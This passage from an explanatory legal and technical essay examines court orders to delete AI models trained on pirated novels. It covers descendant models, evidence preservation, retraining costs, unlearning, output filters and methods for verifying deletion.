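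An order that covers anything derived "in whole or in part" would include that small model. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because even a little unlawful data requires deleting the whole model. He would first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data, then consider the developer's culpability, the hardship to each side and the alternatives to deletion. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed his article for Jotwell in 2025, objects that courts would struggle to value the data, and that avoiding such calculations is one of deletion's main advantages. Her objection is stronger for descendants, since a court would have to value both the novels' contribution to the original model and the original's contribution to the new one.

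More simply, the court could order the company to delete every descendant that contains the original weights, and a distilled model only if tests find the novels in it or the company made it to evade the order. The court could also set a numerical limit, like the Diffusion Rule's one-tenth threshold for generated training data. Such a limit would spare a model trained on a few thousand of the chatbot's answers.

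Most text the model generated could stay. A hospital's letter doesn't contain material from the novels just because the chatbot drafted it. The company should delete answers that reproduce the novels and any generated text it is keeping to train a replacement. Nobody could reliably trace later models whose developers collected the chatbot's answers from the web, so an order should not try to cover them.

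The company might also want to use the model one last time, to write synthetic training data for its successor. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this in which a developer generates data deliberately unlike the original, as a "clean room" between the protected works and a new model. In the paper's test on pictures of flowers, a classifier trained on the synthetic pictures was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the originals. Synthetic data has probably improved since. But under the order in this example, the new model would still be a descendant of the old one, however little it resembled the novels.

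### Keeping evidence of a model that has to go

Courts normally require parties to a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence, and the weights may be the best evidence in other cases. If another novelist is suing the company, her expert needs the weights to calculate how likely the model is to produce passages from her book. The company may also appeal, and winning would be worth little if it had already destroyed the model.

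The court could order the company to stop using the model immediately and give one encrypted copy to an independent custodian, who would delete it when the last case ended. The Everalbum and Edmodo orders allowed a similar delay. One copy of the finished weights would be enough for most claims about memorization, so the company would not need to keep 98 terabytes of checkpoints.

Once Britain's offence of possessing a child sexual abuse image generator is in force, a private custodian could not safely hold one, so the police would be a better custodian.

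The company should keep its training records even after it deletes the model. They show which checkpoints existed and who received copies, and the company will need them to show that it left the novels out of the replacement.

### The cost of a replacement

Meta used 7.0 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 70B. In late November 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, training the model again would cost about $21 million.

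The price varies by source and over time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the mid-October price at $2.74 for actual rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The table applies all three prices to Meta's figures for its Llama 3.1 models.

| Model | H100 hours | At $2.74 | At $2.95 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | $4.0 million | $4.3 million | $5.2 million |
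| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | $19.2 million | $20.7 million | $24.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | $84.5 million | $91.0 million | $108.9 million |

*Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss model with 70 billion weights, provides a check. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1. The main run took around 6 million chip-hours on a related Nvidia chip, not counting failures and downtime. The Apertus team estimated that, with overheads, 4,096 chips could do the job in about 90 days. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $26 million at $2.95 an hour.

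These figures leave out staff, data cleaning and experiments, and the experiments can use a lot of computing time. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the logged training runs for the next version of the Swiss models took about 2 million hours, while the project's total allocation was 9 million. A company repeating a known recipe should need fewer experiments.

Even at twice the estimate, retraining would cost less than 3% of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle its piracy case. For a large developer with a model of this size, damages could therefore be a much greater threat than retraining, though either could put a small company out of business.

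The company may also have a cheaper option. If it saved a hundred evenly spaced checkpoints and used the novels only in the last tenth of training, it could restart from the ninetieth checkpoint and redo a tenth of the work for about $2 million. An order to delete every checkpoint immediately would rule this out. But developers commonly mix their sources throughout training, so even the first checkpoint might have been trained on the novels.

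The company could also build on somebody else's open-weight model. Continuing to train the 70B Apertus model took 1.5 million hours, or about $4.4 million at the same price. The company would have to choose the model carefully, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on pirated books too.

### What changes for users

A replacement model can disrupt users even if it is as capable as the old one. Achille and colleagues point out that small changes in training, even with the same data, can alter a model's behaviour enough to break systems built on it. A hospital that had checked the old chatbot's summaries would have to check the new one's, and a programmer might find that the new model no longer returned answers in the format her software expected.

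Shutting the chatbot down at once would also leave customers without the service for about three months while the company retrained the model. The court could instead stop new sales and give existing customers a deadline to switch. Christina Lee's criticism of the Rite Aid order applies here too. She compares some deletion orders to product recalls, which can begin with warnings or minor repairs and escalate to a halt in production and refunds. The comparison works better for a model that produces harmful answers than for one that was built unlawfully, since a warning label doesn't make up for training on pirated novels.

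### Alternatives to destroying the whole model

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) presented unlearning as a potential way to remove memorized material after training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues are more sceptical in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). They mainly argue that people use "unlearning" for two different things: removing the effect of training data from the weights, and suppressing unwanted output.

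| Method | What it removes from the weights | What it only hides |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the novels | All effects of the excluded files | Nothing |
| Retraining the affected parts of a split model | All effects of the excluded files | Nothing |
| Approximate unlearning | An uncertain share of what the model learned from the novels | Text that remains in the weights but has become less likely to appear |
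| Output filters | Nothing | Passages that the filter recognizes |

Retraining is the most reliable method because the new model is not trained on the excluded files, but it may still learn some of the same text from other sources. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs of him. A model retrained without the pirated novels could likewise learn famous passages from reviews and fan sites. The order should therefore specify whether the company must exclude only the pirated files or every copy of the text it can find.

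#### Splitting the training data

A developer can reduce the computation needed to remove material later by dividing the training data into parts, called shards, and training a separate smaller model on each. The finished system combines the models' answers. If someone objects to a book, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, this time without the book.

With 20 equal shards and the same total computing time, retraining one shard would take 350,000 hours of computing time and cost about $1 million. But this saves money only if the disputed data is in a few shards. Suppose the developer distributed 100 pirated novels among the shards at random. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the developer would probably have to retrain all 20.

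A developer could put everything from one source into a single shard and drop that shard if a court objected. Achille and colleagues warn that a model trained on such uniform data may be biased towards it and weaken the whole system. Smaller shards also produce weaker models, and running many of them makes answers slower. In tests on image classification, the best methods removed an item with as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining, but the system made more mistakes. The company in the example can't use this approach on its existing model, because a developer has to split the data before training begins.

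Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, also requires a decision in advance. Its strength depends on two settings, ε and δ, and smaller values give more protection. If someone tests whether a book was in the training data and accepts a false alarm rate of α, the chance of correctly detecting the book is at most

e^ε × α + δ

With ε = 0.1, a negligible δ and a false alarm rate of 5%, the limit for one novel is about 5.5%, barely better than the 5% expected from guessing. For a group, ε grows in proportion to the number of books. With 30 novels it reaches 3, and the limit rises to just over 100%, which is no protection. Differential privacy therefore suits one person's deletion request better than a claim over a whole pirated library. The noise also tends to make the model worse, especially on rare subjects.

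#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning starts with the finished model. Some methods estimate how the unwanted data changed the weights and try to reverse the effect. Others train the model further so that it stops producing the material. Both should take much less computation than retraining, but Achille and colleagues explain that the usual estimates of a training item's influence become unreliable in large networks. Both kinds of method can also make the model's answers on other subjects worse.

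Developers usually test unlearning by asking the model questions, which measures its output rather than its contents. For novels, an expert could instead calculate the probability that the model generates each passage, before and after unlearning. Suppose unlearning reduces that probability from 0.5 to 0.001. A user who needed five tries for a 95% chance of getting the passage would now need 2,995, so the text would seem to have disappeared from the chatbot. Yet the probability would still be many orders of magnitude higher than in a model that had never seen the book.

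Even a very low p would not prove that the text was gone, because suppressed material can return. Bogen and colleagues cite a study in which researchers made a model unlearn hazardous biology and then found that ordinary further training could restore the ability. A customer adapting the model for other work might therefore restore suppressed material by accident. That study tested a skill rather than the text of a book, but Ma and colleagues got a similar result for memorized text with the chat version of Llama 3.1.

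Users can also reintroduce unlearned material through the prompt. If a user pastes in a chapter the model has unlearned, the model can discuss it as though the unlearning had never happened. This is a problem if the aim is to prevent dangerous uses of the information, but it is not evidence that the weights still contain the chapter.

Bogen and colleagues do not expect unlearning methods to improve significantly soon. They suggest that courts and regulators decide what counts as a reasonable effort for each purpose instead of demanding perfect results. That standard seems right when a company is trying to prevent infringing answers. It is less satisfactory if the copy in the weights is itself unlawful, because the company may only have made that copy harder to find.

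#### Output filters

A filter can be enough when the harm comes entirely from what users see. Bogen and colleagues compare this with a 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results out of searches in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

To filter out passages from the novels, the company must keep the text or something calculated from it, so an order to destroy every copy might prevent it from running a good filter. The court could let the company keep fingerprints of short passages, but these would miss reworded text. Filters also failed in some of Ahmed and colleagues' tests on commercial chatbots.

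A filter on the company's chatbot doesn't affect copies of the weights that customers run themselves, so an order that accepts filtering makes sense only if the company also gets those copies back or has customers delete them.

### Proving that the model is gone

After deleting the files, the company can have a senior officer certify the deletion under penalty of perjury. This makes lying risky, but the officer can only swear to what she knows. If an engineer left a checkpoint on an old drive two years ago, she may unknowingly certify a deletion that was incomplete.

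A certificate is more useful with an inventory that gives each file's location, date, recipients and cryptographic hash. An outside assessor can calculate the hash before deletion and compare it with the training records, which prevents the company from deleting a harmless file and calling it the model. The assessor can then search the company's storage for other files with the same hash.

That search finds only exact copies, since compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its hash. To find altered versions, the assessor could keep a random sample of a million of the original weights and compare other models against it. The sample would be about two megabytes, far too little to run the model. Many fine-tuned versions would still closely match it, but someone trying to hide a copy could defeat the comparison by rearranging the weights without changing what the model does.

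Assessors can also examine access logs, interview engineers and check bills from cloud providers. If the company claims to have deleted 98 terabytes from rented storage, its bill should fall. Assessors can also test the replacement chatbot. If it reproduces the same passages from the novels with the same mistakes, the company may have reused the old weights. This test could expose a model that the company is secretly running, but not a copy kept on an offline drive.

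Even together, these checks cannot show that every copy is gone, because assessors can search only the places they know about. An employee could have copied the 140-gigabyte file long before the court's order, in about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, a common office network speed. The transfer might appear in the logs, if the company kept them.

The officer can truthfully certify only that the company deleted every copy it found in a search that she describes. The order can make the company responsible for any copy it should have found. It can also require the company to keep the list of hashes after deleting the models, so that a court can identify an exact copy that turns up years later and look up who received it.
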